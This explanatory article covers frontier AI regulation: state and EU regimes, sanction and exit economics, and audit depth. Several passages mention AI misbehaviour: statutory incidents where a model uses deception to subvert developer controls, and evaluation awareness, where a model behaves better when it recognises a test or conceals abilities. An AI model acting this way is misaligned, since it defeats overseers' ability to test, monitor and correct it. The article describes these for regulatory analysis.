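# How frontier AI regulators balance strict audits against industry cooperation and the threat of exit

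## Who oversees frontier AI, and what they need from developers

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws and voluntary agreements through which governments oversee the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, coding tools and autonomous software agents. Most of it is very new. The European Union's rules for such models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Three American states have also passed laws. California's, available in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies in stages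 from the same date.

The state legislatures were concerned with rare and very large harms. All three acts define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

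The authorities that enforce these rules start from a weak position. They oversee a handful of companies that know far more about their own models than any official does. Those companies can choose how readily to share what they know and whether to sell in a territory at all.

### Frontier developers and training compute

All three states define a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

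Training compute is the count of those operations. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of a model's internal numbers, called weights, by small amounts, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. Later rounds of training that refine the model's behaviour also count towards the total. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, while a hundred thousand such chips running nonstop at full speed would need just under twelve days. Few organisations own or can rent that much hardware, so the threshold applies to few companies.

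Legislators favor compute as a measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, while a model's abilities become clear only in testing. But compute is a rough measure of danger. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. It also told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether an outsider could verify which companies they cover. The EU's threshold is lower. Under its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise.

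### What an outside audit can establish

In an audit, someone outside the company examines a developer's models, practices or records against stated criteria. Without one, officials rely on what the developer writes about itself. The state laws require a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

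Even an honest report of this kind can leave an official unsure, because the developer chose the tests, wrote the summary, and may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements, with an exception for those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that sincerely reports the results of a mediocre test is probably not breaking the law.

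An auditor with the unredacted records can check whether the company ran the tests it described, on the model it released, and whether bad results reached the people who decided on the release. The auditor can also look for results left out of the company's summary. Even a truthful company cannot settle these points by vouching for itself. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

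What an audit can show depends largely on its criteria. An auditor who checks a company against its own safety framework may find full compliance even if the framework is weak. Finding out whether the model is dangerous is a separate task that requires access to the model and people who know how to test it.

### Why the regulator depends on the regulated

The rules cover so few companies that officials have few other firms to compare each one with, and they lose a large share of their evidence if a single firm withholds information. Oversight funding also depends on a small group, since New York and Illinois both charge large frontier developers proportionate shares of the cost. If five companies paid equally and one left, each of the others would pay a quarter more.

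Models also arrive faster than officials can study them. A developer in any of the three states may publish its report when it deploys the model, so the authority may first read the risk assessment on the day customers get access. A voluntary federal scheme would give agencies 30 days of access before a wider release, according to *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) by the London law firm Slaughter and May; the administration had planned 90 days but shortened the period to meet industry concerns. Legislation is slower still. The governor of Illinois signed the state's act in July 2026, as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported, and the audit duty begins about a year and a half later. By then developers will almost certainly have replaced the models legislators had in mind.

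Evidence is the hardest thing for regulators to obtain without developers' help. Developers must report "critical safety incidents," which include a model using deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The evidence of such an incident is in the developer's own logs. The rule adopted by the Illinois General Assembly gives a developer 72 hours to report after it learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's rule is similar, and California allows 15 days from discovery. Because each deadline depends on when the developer learns of an incident, a company that monitors its models closely will have to report more often than one that barely monitors them.

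Expertise is also scarce, because most people who have trained or tested a frontier model did so as employees or contractors of the few firms that can afford to build one. A public authority has to hire from the same small group.

California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and New York's repeated the phrase. California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they take serious concerns to the authorities. This lets information reach the authorities without going through management, but only if an employee comes forward.

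### Forms of cooperation and forms of exit

Cooperation is what a developer gives beyond what an authority could force from it quickly. A report that arrives on the last lawful day is compliance, while a telephone call on the evening of the incident is cooperation. The main forms are these:

- early access, so that officials can test a model before its release;
- candid disclosure of doubts, near misses and bad results that no reporting duty covers;
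- staff time, when engineers explain a system to the people who oversee it;
- outside assessment that the developer commissions without a legal duty to do so;
- signature of a voluntary code or accord.

In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, under which independent verification organisations will assess AI models and systems. The scheme is voluntary and starts on 1 January, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor. CIO Dive reported that a second bill sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

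Exit is the withdrawal of a product, an activity, computing capacity or the company itself from a regulator's territory, wholly or in part. It can take the form of:

- a delayed launch, with the model on sale elsewhere first;
- a partial launch, without the features that attract the most regulation;
- withdrawal of a service that customers already use;
- relocation of training, research or staff;
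- construction or rental of data centres in another country;
- a move of the headquarters or the legal seat.

These forms of exit differ greatly in cost, and people who threaten exit seldom specify which one they mean. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel on 1 December 2026 that inconsistent state rules weigh most on smaller businesses and could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. His prediction concerns small firms under conflicting rules, whose situation differs from that of a frontier developer with more than $500 million of revenue facing one strict authority. For such developers, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts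 instead that many will probably follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are.

### The regimes in December 2026

The state entries below follow the three statutes, and the EU entries follow the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Regime | Overseer | Binding or voluntary | Audit duty | Power to stop a model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Commission, through its AI Office | Binding; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No yearly audit; the Commission may evaluate models | Yes: restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
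| UK | AI Security Institute (tests models by agreement) | Voluntary | None | None | None |
| California | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | Binding since January 2026 | None | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Office within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Binding from 1 January 2027 | None | None on safety grounds; developer must file a disclosure statement to operate | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
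| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Binding from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | Yearly, from 2028 | None on safety grounds; developer must file a disclosure statement to operate | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| US federal | Several agencies, under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | None | None in the voluntary framework; the government has used export controls | None in the voluntary framework |

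The disclosure statement in New York and Illinois is closer to a registration than a licence. It covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and filing it gives officials no authority to decide whether the model is safe. A developer that operates without one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day and owes its unpaid share of the costs.

For a developer with $10 billion of worldwide revenue, the maximum EU penalty is $300 million, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. State penalties can accumulate across violations, but it would take a hundred maximum penalties to match the EU figure.

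The US federal government has the thinnest framework of the American regimes but has taken the most drastic action. In June 2026, after concerns that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it directed the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both. Anthropic cited the difficulty of checking nationality in real time and suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. Slaughter and May report that the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, although limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States. Anthropic was following an order rather than choosing to leave the market, but the episode shows how quickly a model can become unavailable. It also shows that a government without a frontier AI statute may still have a crude way to restrict access to models.

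The binding regimes have moved towards common requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that developers must implement and publish. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Illinois closely mirrored both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

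Congress could still change how the United States oversees frontier AI. Proposals before it include independent audits, evaluations before deployment and mechanisms to suspend dangerous systems, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. None is yet law, and the federal approach currently relies on voluntary measures such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for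 One AI Rulebook* (2026). She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, who had not signed on to the changes as of 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### When more stringency might yield less safety

Stringency is how demanding a regime is overall, including its requirements, the depth and frequency of its audits, and its sanctions. Without any stringency, safety depends on each company's goodwill, so some increase ought to help. Further increases may not help when a regime is already very strict. A developer under heavy pressure can hide problems by monitoring less or writing less down, stall by answering slowly and redacting heavily, or leave.

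An invented example shows why it is hard to detect when developers hide incidents. Suppose developers have 20 reportable incidents in a year and report 16. The legislature then triples the penalties. Developers take more care and have only 16 incidents the next year, but they are also warier of disclosing what they find and report only half. Incidents have fallen by a fifth, while unreported incidents have doubled from 4 to 8. The regulator sees only that reports have fallen from 16 to 8, and could easily conclude that the danger has halved.

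Regulators can see a company leave more easily than they can detect a hidden incident, but its reasons for leaving are harder to establish. A company that holds back a model may blame a rule when the real cause was cost, a shortage of chips or an unfinished product, and officials have little evidence to check that claim. An auditor with access to internal logs could estimate how many incidents a developer missed or didn't disclose. But a deeper audit also makes oversight stricter, which may change the behaviour the auditor is trying to measure. At what point does stricter oversight reduce safety because developers hide problems, stall or leave, and how would a regulator know?

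## The two conditions a regime must meet: compliance and participation

A developer that dislikes a rule can obey it, break it in secret or leave. A regime works only if the developer is better off obeying than cheating (the compliance condition) and better off obeying than leaving (the participation condition). A larger sanction makes cheating less attractive, but it can also drive out honest developers, because regulators sometimes punish them by mistake. A small model shows when a single sanction can satisfy both conditions.

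### Deriving the two conditions

The comparison between obeying and cheating goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose article *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated fines as one of the costs a would-be offender weighs. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) surveyed the research that followed and gave the rule in its simplest form: a firm complies if and only if its compliance cost is no greater than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

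Suppose a company would save $10 million by skipping a safety test. If the fine is $50 million and the chance of paying it is one in four, the expected fine is $12.5 million and the company runs the test. If the chance is one in ten, the expected fine is $5 million and the company skips it. The regulator could respond with more inspections or a bigger fine. Inspections cost money, while a bigger fine costs almost nothing to enact, so rare inspections with enormous fines seem to be the better choice.

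In this simple version, inspectors never punish a compliant firm and the firm cannot leave. Allowing for mistakes and for exit takes six quantities, with money in billions of dollars a year:

- V is what staying in the territory is worth to the developer, compared with leaving, before it bears any of the costs below.
- C is the cost of complying with the rules, for example by running extra tests or delaying a release.
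- k is the burden of the audit itself, such as staff time and the risk that secrets leak. The developer bears it whether or not it complies.
- F is the sanction.
- p is the chance of a sanction when the developer violates the rules.
- q is the chance of a sanction when the developer complies, perhaps because a test gave a wrong result or an official read an ambiguous rule differently.

The chance p is usually smaller than the chance of an audit. As Heyes (1994) pointed out, an inspection may miss a violation, or find it without producing enough evidence for a penalty. If an audit is certain, catches half of all violations and yields usable evidence in four out of five of those cases, p is 0.40.

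The developer's three choices then have these values:

- obeying: V − C − k − qF
- cheating: V − k − pF
- leaving: 0

The compliance condition is that obeying pays at least as well as cheating. V and k appear on both sides and drop out, which leaves:

(p − q)F ≥ C

The participation condition is that obeying pays at least as well as leaving:

V − C − k − qF ≥ 0

Solving both for F gives a floor and a ceiling for the sanction:

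C / (p − q) ≤ F ≤ (V − C − k) / q

The floor on the fine depends on the gap between p and q. If auditors punished compliant developers as often as violators, the gap would be zero and no fine would make compliance worthwhile. The ceiling exists only because auditors sometimes punish compliant developers by mistake. If q were zero, a compliant developer would never pay a fine, so it would stay as long as V was at least C + k, regardless of the fine's size.

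### A worked example

The figures in this table are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

| Case | V | C | k | p | q | Floor | Ceiling | Can a sanction work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic audit | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.00 | No |
| Deeper audit, fewer wrongful sanctions | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 1.50 | Yes |
| Deeper audit, as many wrongful sanctions | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.60 | No |
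| Basic audit, very valuable market | 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 190 | Yes |

Under the basic audit, the fine must be at least $1.14 billion to deter cheating and at most $1.00 billion to keep an honest developer in the market, so no fine does both. If the fine is below about $1.13 billion, the developer stays and cheats. If it is higher, the developer leaves. A regulator who saw it leave might reasonably conclude that the fine was too high. Lowering the fine would bring the developer back, but it would then cheat in secret.

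A deeper audit costs the developer another $20 million a year. If it also raises p to 0.60 and cuts q to 0.02, any fine between $0.69 billion and $1.50 billion works. But if the auditors catch more violators and still sanction 5% of compliant developers, the added cost lowers the ceiling to $0.60 billion and no fine works. A more intrusive audit can therefore make a developer more willing to stay, but only if it also makes the auditors less likely to punish compliant developers.

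Cheaper compliance lowers the floor and raises the ceiling. If the same safety cost $0.38 billion instead of $0.40 billion, the basic audit would have a floor of $1.09 billion and a ceiling of $1.40 billion. The example is sensitive to such small changes because the developer gains little from staying in the market, which is worth $0.55 billion to it but already costs it $0.50 billion.

With V at $10 billion, the ceiling is $190 billion and exit hardly matters. Much of the argument over strict AI rules is therefore about V. The developer knows both V and C better than the regulator does, and it has good reason to understate V and overstate C. Companies' past moves are better evidence of V than their statements about what they might move.

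### Existing fines against the floor

The EU's maximum penalty for a developer with $10 billion of revenue is $300 million, about a quarter of the $1.14 billion floor. A developer would need $38 billion of revenue for the maximum to reach that floor, or $23 billion under the deeper and more accurate audit. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a prosecutor would have to prove more than 1,100 separate violations to reach the floor.

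Multiplying a fine by p − q gives the most a developer has reason to spend on compliance. Under the basic audit, p − q is 0.35, so a $1 million penalty justifies spending up to $350,000. The $3 million penalty for repeat violations in New York and Illinois justifies about $1 million, and the $300 million EU fine justifies $105 million.

The state laws are still useful despite these sums. Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents probably costs far less than $400 million, and a penalty in the low millions may come close to matching the cost of the cheaper duties. It can't match the cost of holding back a valuable model, but the state laws mostly don't require that.

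The EU can also restrict an AI model or take it off the market. The sanction is then the loss of V. Under the basic audit, if V is $0.55 billion, the threat of removal can induce only $0.19 billion of compliance spending, less than half of what is needed. If V is $10 billion, it can induce $3.5 billion. The threat therefore works best on the companies that would lose most by leaving, whose own threats to leave are also the least believable.

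### Why regulators cannot simply raise the fine

Statutes often cap fines, and even where they don't, a severe penalty that officials almost never impose can look arbitrary and unfair. A company also cannot pay more than it owns. Heyes's survey cites evidence that some large American corporations put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which protects the parent's wealth.

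A bigger fine can also lower p, because a company that faces one has more reason to hire lawyers. William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), complained that companies contested four out of five of his decisions in court. Suppose a developer has a 0.40 chance of paying a $1 billion fine. If a $2 billion fine leads it to spend enough on its defence to cut that chance to 0.15, the expected fine falls from $400 million to $300 million. Heyes describes a model of illegal waste dumping by Nowell and Shogren (1994) in which higher fines could increase dumping for this reason, while making legal disposal cheaper reliably reduced it.

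A heavy fine for breaking a rule can also discourage firms from reporting that they broke it, so more breaches go unrepaired. Livernois and McKenna (1999), also in Heyes's account, modelled this problem for pollution standards and found that the regulator may do better with a lower fine for the breach and a much steeper one for concealing it. Frontier AI laws rely on developers to report their own incidents, so the same trade-off should apply.

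### How low fines can still sustain compliance

American firms appeared to comply with environmental law most of the time even though fines were small, whereas Becker's rule predicts that they would mostly ignore it. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) examined records from several states, including Connecticut, where officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year. They imposed penalties in 21 cases, and the average penalty was $221, which works out to less than $6 per known violation.

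Some of that compliance may not have been real, since agencies count a firm as compliant until they show otherwise. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated that only 3% of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. A less damning early study by a White House council found that 65% of industrial sources broke the limits, but that they were in violation only 11% of the time. Even so, firms complied a good deal considering how little they were punished.

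Harrington explains that regulators put firms in a lenient group or a strict one according to their records. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict group, where inspections are more frequent and fines are higher. It can return only after an inspector finds it complying. A firm in the strict group therefore complies partly to avoid the fine and partly to return to the lenient group.

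*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the scheme on 114 undergraduates at Purdue University. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars per period. The lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, and the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. A participant in the strict group who passed an inspection had a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group. After each period, the experiment had a 90% chance of continuing, so future costs counted slightly less than present ones.

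The expected fine in the strict group is 150, less than the 200 it costs to comply, so cheating is cheaper in any single period. But a participant who always cheats never leaves the strict group. Under the paper's formulas, the expected cost of permanent cheating, starting from the strict group, is 1,500. Complying until release, and cheating only while in the lenient group, costs about 877. If the chance of release after a clean inspection falls from 90% to 10%, that strategy costs about 1,737, and permanent cheating becomes the better choice. The prospect of lighter treatment can therefore replace much of the large fine that would otherwise be needed to deter cheating.

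The students responded in the predicted direction, but less strongly than predicted. In the version with a 90% chance of release, they complied 11% of the time in the lenient group and 63% in the strict group. An earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues (2004) found compliance rates of 12% and 75%. Outside the laboratory, Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills in which firms caught violating faced more frequent inspections for one or two quarters, as the model assumes. A study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deterred later violations only slightly.

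The scheme is attractive for a frontier AI regulator because a smaller fine is less likely to breach the participation ceiling. The regulator could audit developers with clean records lightly and the rest more heavily. But with the numbers above, a firm following its best strategy would spend only about 31% of its time in the strict group and would violate the rules for the other 69%. That may be acceptable for minor emissions, where a regulator cares about the average, but it is a poor result for a precaution against mass casualties.

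The scheme also depends on what the regulator knows. In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, a reply to Harrington, Raymond (1999) showed that Harrington's results rely heavily on the assumptions that firms are identical and that their compliance costs are known, and may not hold otherwise. AI developers differ in size, products and safety practices, and their costs are largely private.

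Inspection errors can also do lasting damage. Greenberg (1984) proposed a third group for habitual offenders that firms can never leave, which sharply reduces violations if inspectors make no errors. Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes classify compliant firms as violators, every firm eventually ends up in the third group and the agency has to inspect all of them every period. A developer that foresaw this would weigh it when deciding whether to stay.

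Heyes and Rickman (1999) offered a different explanation for the same puzzle in *Regulatory dealing*. An agency may tolerate violations in one area in exchange for compliance in another. Suppose compliance costs a firm 15 in each of two areas and the largest fine is 10. If the agency punishes every violation, the firm complies in neither area and pays 20 in fines. If the agency offers to ignore one area if the firm complies in the other, the firm accepts, because 15 is less than 20. The same bargain reduces compliance by a firm whose costs are below 10 in each area, since that firm would have complied in both without it. The agency usually can't tell which kind of firm it is dealing with.

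### A weak AI safety rule that backfires

Much of this evidence comes from smokestacks and storage tanks. In AI, unlike in those cases, the company that trains a general-purpose model often sells it to others, who adapt it for hospitals, banks or law firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models the relationship between the developer and one such specialist. The developer first invests in the model's safety and performance, and the specialist then adds to both. They share the revenue, which rises with safety and performance, but each extra unit of investment costs more than the one before. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both, and either company can drop out if the business is no longer profitable.

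The result is easiest to see in Laufer and colleagues' simpler version, which covers only safety. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no rule, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.50 and each company earns about 0.19. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product to at least 0.49. The developer's best response is to contribute nothing, so the specialist must supply all 0.49 or drop out. It stays because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The developer's profit rises to about 0.25, while the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

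The rule backfires because it guarantees that the specialist will make up any shortfall in safety the developer leaves. Only the specialist's option of dropping out limits how much work the developer can push onto it, so the developer pushes until the specialist's participation condition is barely met. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in their model with quadratic costs, some weak rule on the specialist backfires whenever both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. A rule backfires only if the level it requires is at or below what the market would have delivered anyway, and never if it applies to the developer alone.

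Stronger rules on both companies can have the opposite effect. In the simple version, requiring the developer to reach 0.50 and the specialist to reach 1.00 doubles the product's safety and raises each company's profit to 0.25. Without the rule, neither would make the extra investment, because each could profit by leaving it to the other. Regulated companies in this position should want stricter rules, which may help explain why some firms openly ask for them.

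This problem is a reason for caution about proposals to regulate only the uses of AI. It does not count against the three American state laws, which put their duties on the companies that train frontier models. The numbers are stylised, however, and the formal results cover one developer and one specialist with no competitors. The model also assumes that companies either obey the minimum or drop out, so it does not cover cheating.

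### Paying auditors to find violations

In *Both eyes open* (*Journal of Physics: Complexity*, 2024), Bova, Di Stefano and Han asked how a government could get auditors to look hard enough. They were studying what determines p in the two conditions. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the strategies of more successful peers instead of calculating the best move from the start.

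The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. An auditor can invest in good tools, which detect 60% of unsafe companies but leave it with a loss of 1 per company it audits, or it can skip the investment, break even and detect nothing. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding how to behave. They can always be safe, always cut corners, or be safe only when their auditor has good tools. Cutting corners speeds up development and helps a company reach the market first, but it risks disaster. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

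The government wants good auditors but can't tell them from bad ones. In the model, paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails completely, even though the government pays only for results. Companies behave safely when they face good auditors, who then have nothing to catch and earn no bounties. Those auditors stop investing in good tools, and the companies return to unsafe practices.

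The alternative is to pay every auditor and take the money back when the government finds that an auditor missed unsafe conduct. The payment then has to be only slightly larger than the cost of good tools. When Bova and colleagues set the payment at 1.2 and the cost at 1, many auditors became good ones, though some relapsed once companies were behaving well. Mixing the two schemes by turning even a fifth of the payments into bounties destabilised the system.

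The scheme was less effective when Bova and colleagues cut the number of AI companies from 50 to 10, and frontier AI regulators oversee only a handful. The scheme also requires a government that can discover missed violations for itself, which is hard if the evidence is in the developer's own logs. The model does not include collusion between auditors and the companies they examine.

Exit plays no part in this result either. The model assumes that the government can make every company that wants to deploy its systems hire an auditor, so companies cannot escape the rules by leaving. It also assumes that auditors never sanction a safe company, so q is zero. Bova and colleagues find that stronger incentives can slow companies down when the risks are low enough that society would prefer faster progress, but their model cannot show whether those companies would go elsewhere. Neither AI model therefore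 tests the conflict between the floor and the ceiling, which arises only when regulators make mistakes and developers can leave.

### What the models leave out

Reputational damage can partly replace a fine. If news of a violation would cost a developer $700 million in lost business, the total sanction in the deeper-audit example would exceed the $0.69 billion floor even with a state penalty of only $1 million. Customers, investors and employees can all cause such losses. But bad publicity also hurts a company that the regulator has wrongly accused, so reputational losses count towards the participation ceiling as well. An authority that publishes findings based on weak evidence may drive away the developers it most wants to keep.

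Companies also obey for reasons other than money. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics have stressed social norms and corporate culture. Heyes's survey reports that some firms disclose violations honestly even without enforcement, and describes work by Bruno Frey suggesting that coercion can weaken people's willingness to act well. The two conditions have no term for these motives, so they do not distinguish a developer that cooperates from one that does only what the law requires. If a heavier sanction ended cooperation, the regulator would lose evidence even as formal compliance improved.

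In the models, the regulator is also free to choose F and willing to impose it. But a government has reasons to keep a developer in the country, including jobs, tax revenue and its agencies' access to the company's AI models. If officials fear losing these, an empty threat to leave may work as well as a real one. Officials may also yield without such a threat, as the US administration did when it shortened its planned period of early access to new AI models. Once companies expect officials to back down, they act on a smaller F than the one in the statute.

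Catastrophic harm is the hardest case for any system of fines. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, and its developer owns $50 billion of assets. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million. On financial grounds alone, it would refuse to spend $400 million to remove the risk, although society would gain. A larger fine wouldn't change this, because the company couldn't pay it, and no fine can compensate people who have died.

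Regulators can partly avoid this problem by punishing developers for skipping a precaution, such as a test, instead of waiting for harm. A fine then has to outweigh only the cost of the precaution, adjusted for the chances of detection and error. But this works only for precautions that officials can specify in advance and auditors can check.

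## How deep and how often to audit

How well an auditor can check a developer's precautions depends on what the audit covers, what the auditor may examine, when the work takes place, which standard the auditor applies and who reads the result. A more demanding choice on any of these points usually reveals more, but it also takes more of the developer's time and can expose trade secrets or the model itself.

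### What makes an audit deep

The narrowest audit covers one model. It may show that the model refuses to help build a weapon, but not whether the company would notice if someone stole the model. It also misses more capable models that the company uses only internally. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues therefore argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its information security and how its managers make safety decisions. A company-wide audit takes up more people's time, because managers and security staff have to answer questions as well as the model's engineers.

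Auditors can have several kinds of access, and the costs differ a great deal.

| What the auditor may examine | What it can reveal | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Gaps and contradictions in the company's own account | Almost nothing |
| The model, by sending it queries | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, if the auditor thinks to test for them | Some staff and computing time |
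| The model's internals, such as its weights | Possible signs that the model recognises a test or conceals an ability | Exposure of its most valuable asset to theft |
| Staff, through interviews | How the company reached a decision, and doubts that nobody wrote down | Working hours of scarce engineers |
| Internal records, such as logs and full test results | Results missing from the published summary, and whether managers acted on bad news | Exposure of trade secrets, and of evidence that a court could later use |

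Queries alone are a weak test if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than in ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists it among three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. The other two are that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before release, and that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself.

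Developers have good reason to worry about giving auditors access to a model's internals, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive even for that. Both methods protect secrets but make the audit somewhat less thorough, and an auditor who sees only a summary has to trust the system that produced it.

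Timing matters because developers often change a model and its safeguards until shortly before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not properly test whether the final configuration of its safeguards worked. An auditor who insists on testing the final version may delay the launch. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, a two-week delay would cost the developer $140 million in sales, probably far more than the auditor's fee.

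An auditor may judge a developer by its own safety framework, by the law or by a standard the auditor chooses. The developer's own framework is the most predictable and the easiest to pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of confirming the developer's preselected ones. But a developer can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen, and competent auditors may disagree about a new one. Both problems increase the chance of a wrongful finding, which can drive out honest developers. Brundage and colleagues would give developers a formal opportunity to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions.

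They would send the full report to directors and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a redacted version. Wider circulation makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result. It also increases the risk that a leak shows attackers where the safeguards are weak, and staff may say less in interviews if they expect the press to quote them.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

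At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly draws conclusions about one system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At level 2, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

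At level 3, the auditor would take even fewer assumptions on trust. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any material deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons, so Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects at the leading companies.

Suppose a company claims that it monitors every internal use of its newest model. A level 1 auditor might test the monitoring software on one system and take the company's word that it runs on the others. A level 2 auditor could also read internal monitoring records and interview the people who respond to alerts. A level 4 auditor would need proof that the records were complete and that nobody had run the model on other computers.

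No audit available today can rule out a well-organised deception. Auditors are more likely to catch a careless company than a dishonest one, so deeper audits alone can raise the chance of detecting deliberate cheating only up to a point.

Brundage and colleagues try to limit the burden by matching the auditor's access to the scope and level of the audit, and by automating procedures where possible. They point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. The comparison is fair for documents but weaker for model weights, because a rival that obtained leaked weights could run the model itself.

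Their proposal also covers some smaller companies that the state laws mostly exempt. Those laws reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, while Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. They would therefore recommend at least level 1 for a start-up with a leading model and $100 million in revenue.

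Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional stake in more auditing, but they acknowledge that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Their remedies include accreditation for auditors and a non-profit body to supervise them, similar to the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

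### Once a year or every four months

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from transparency to verification, since earlier laws generally relied on documents that developers wrote themselves. The auditor's main job is to check whether a developer follows its own safety guidelines and makes the legally required disclosures, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026).

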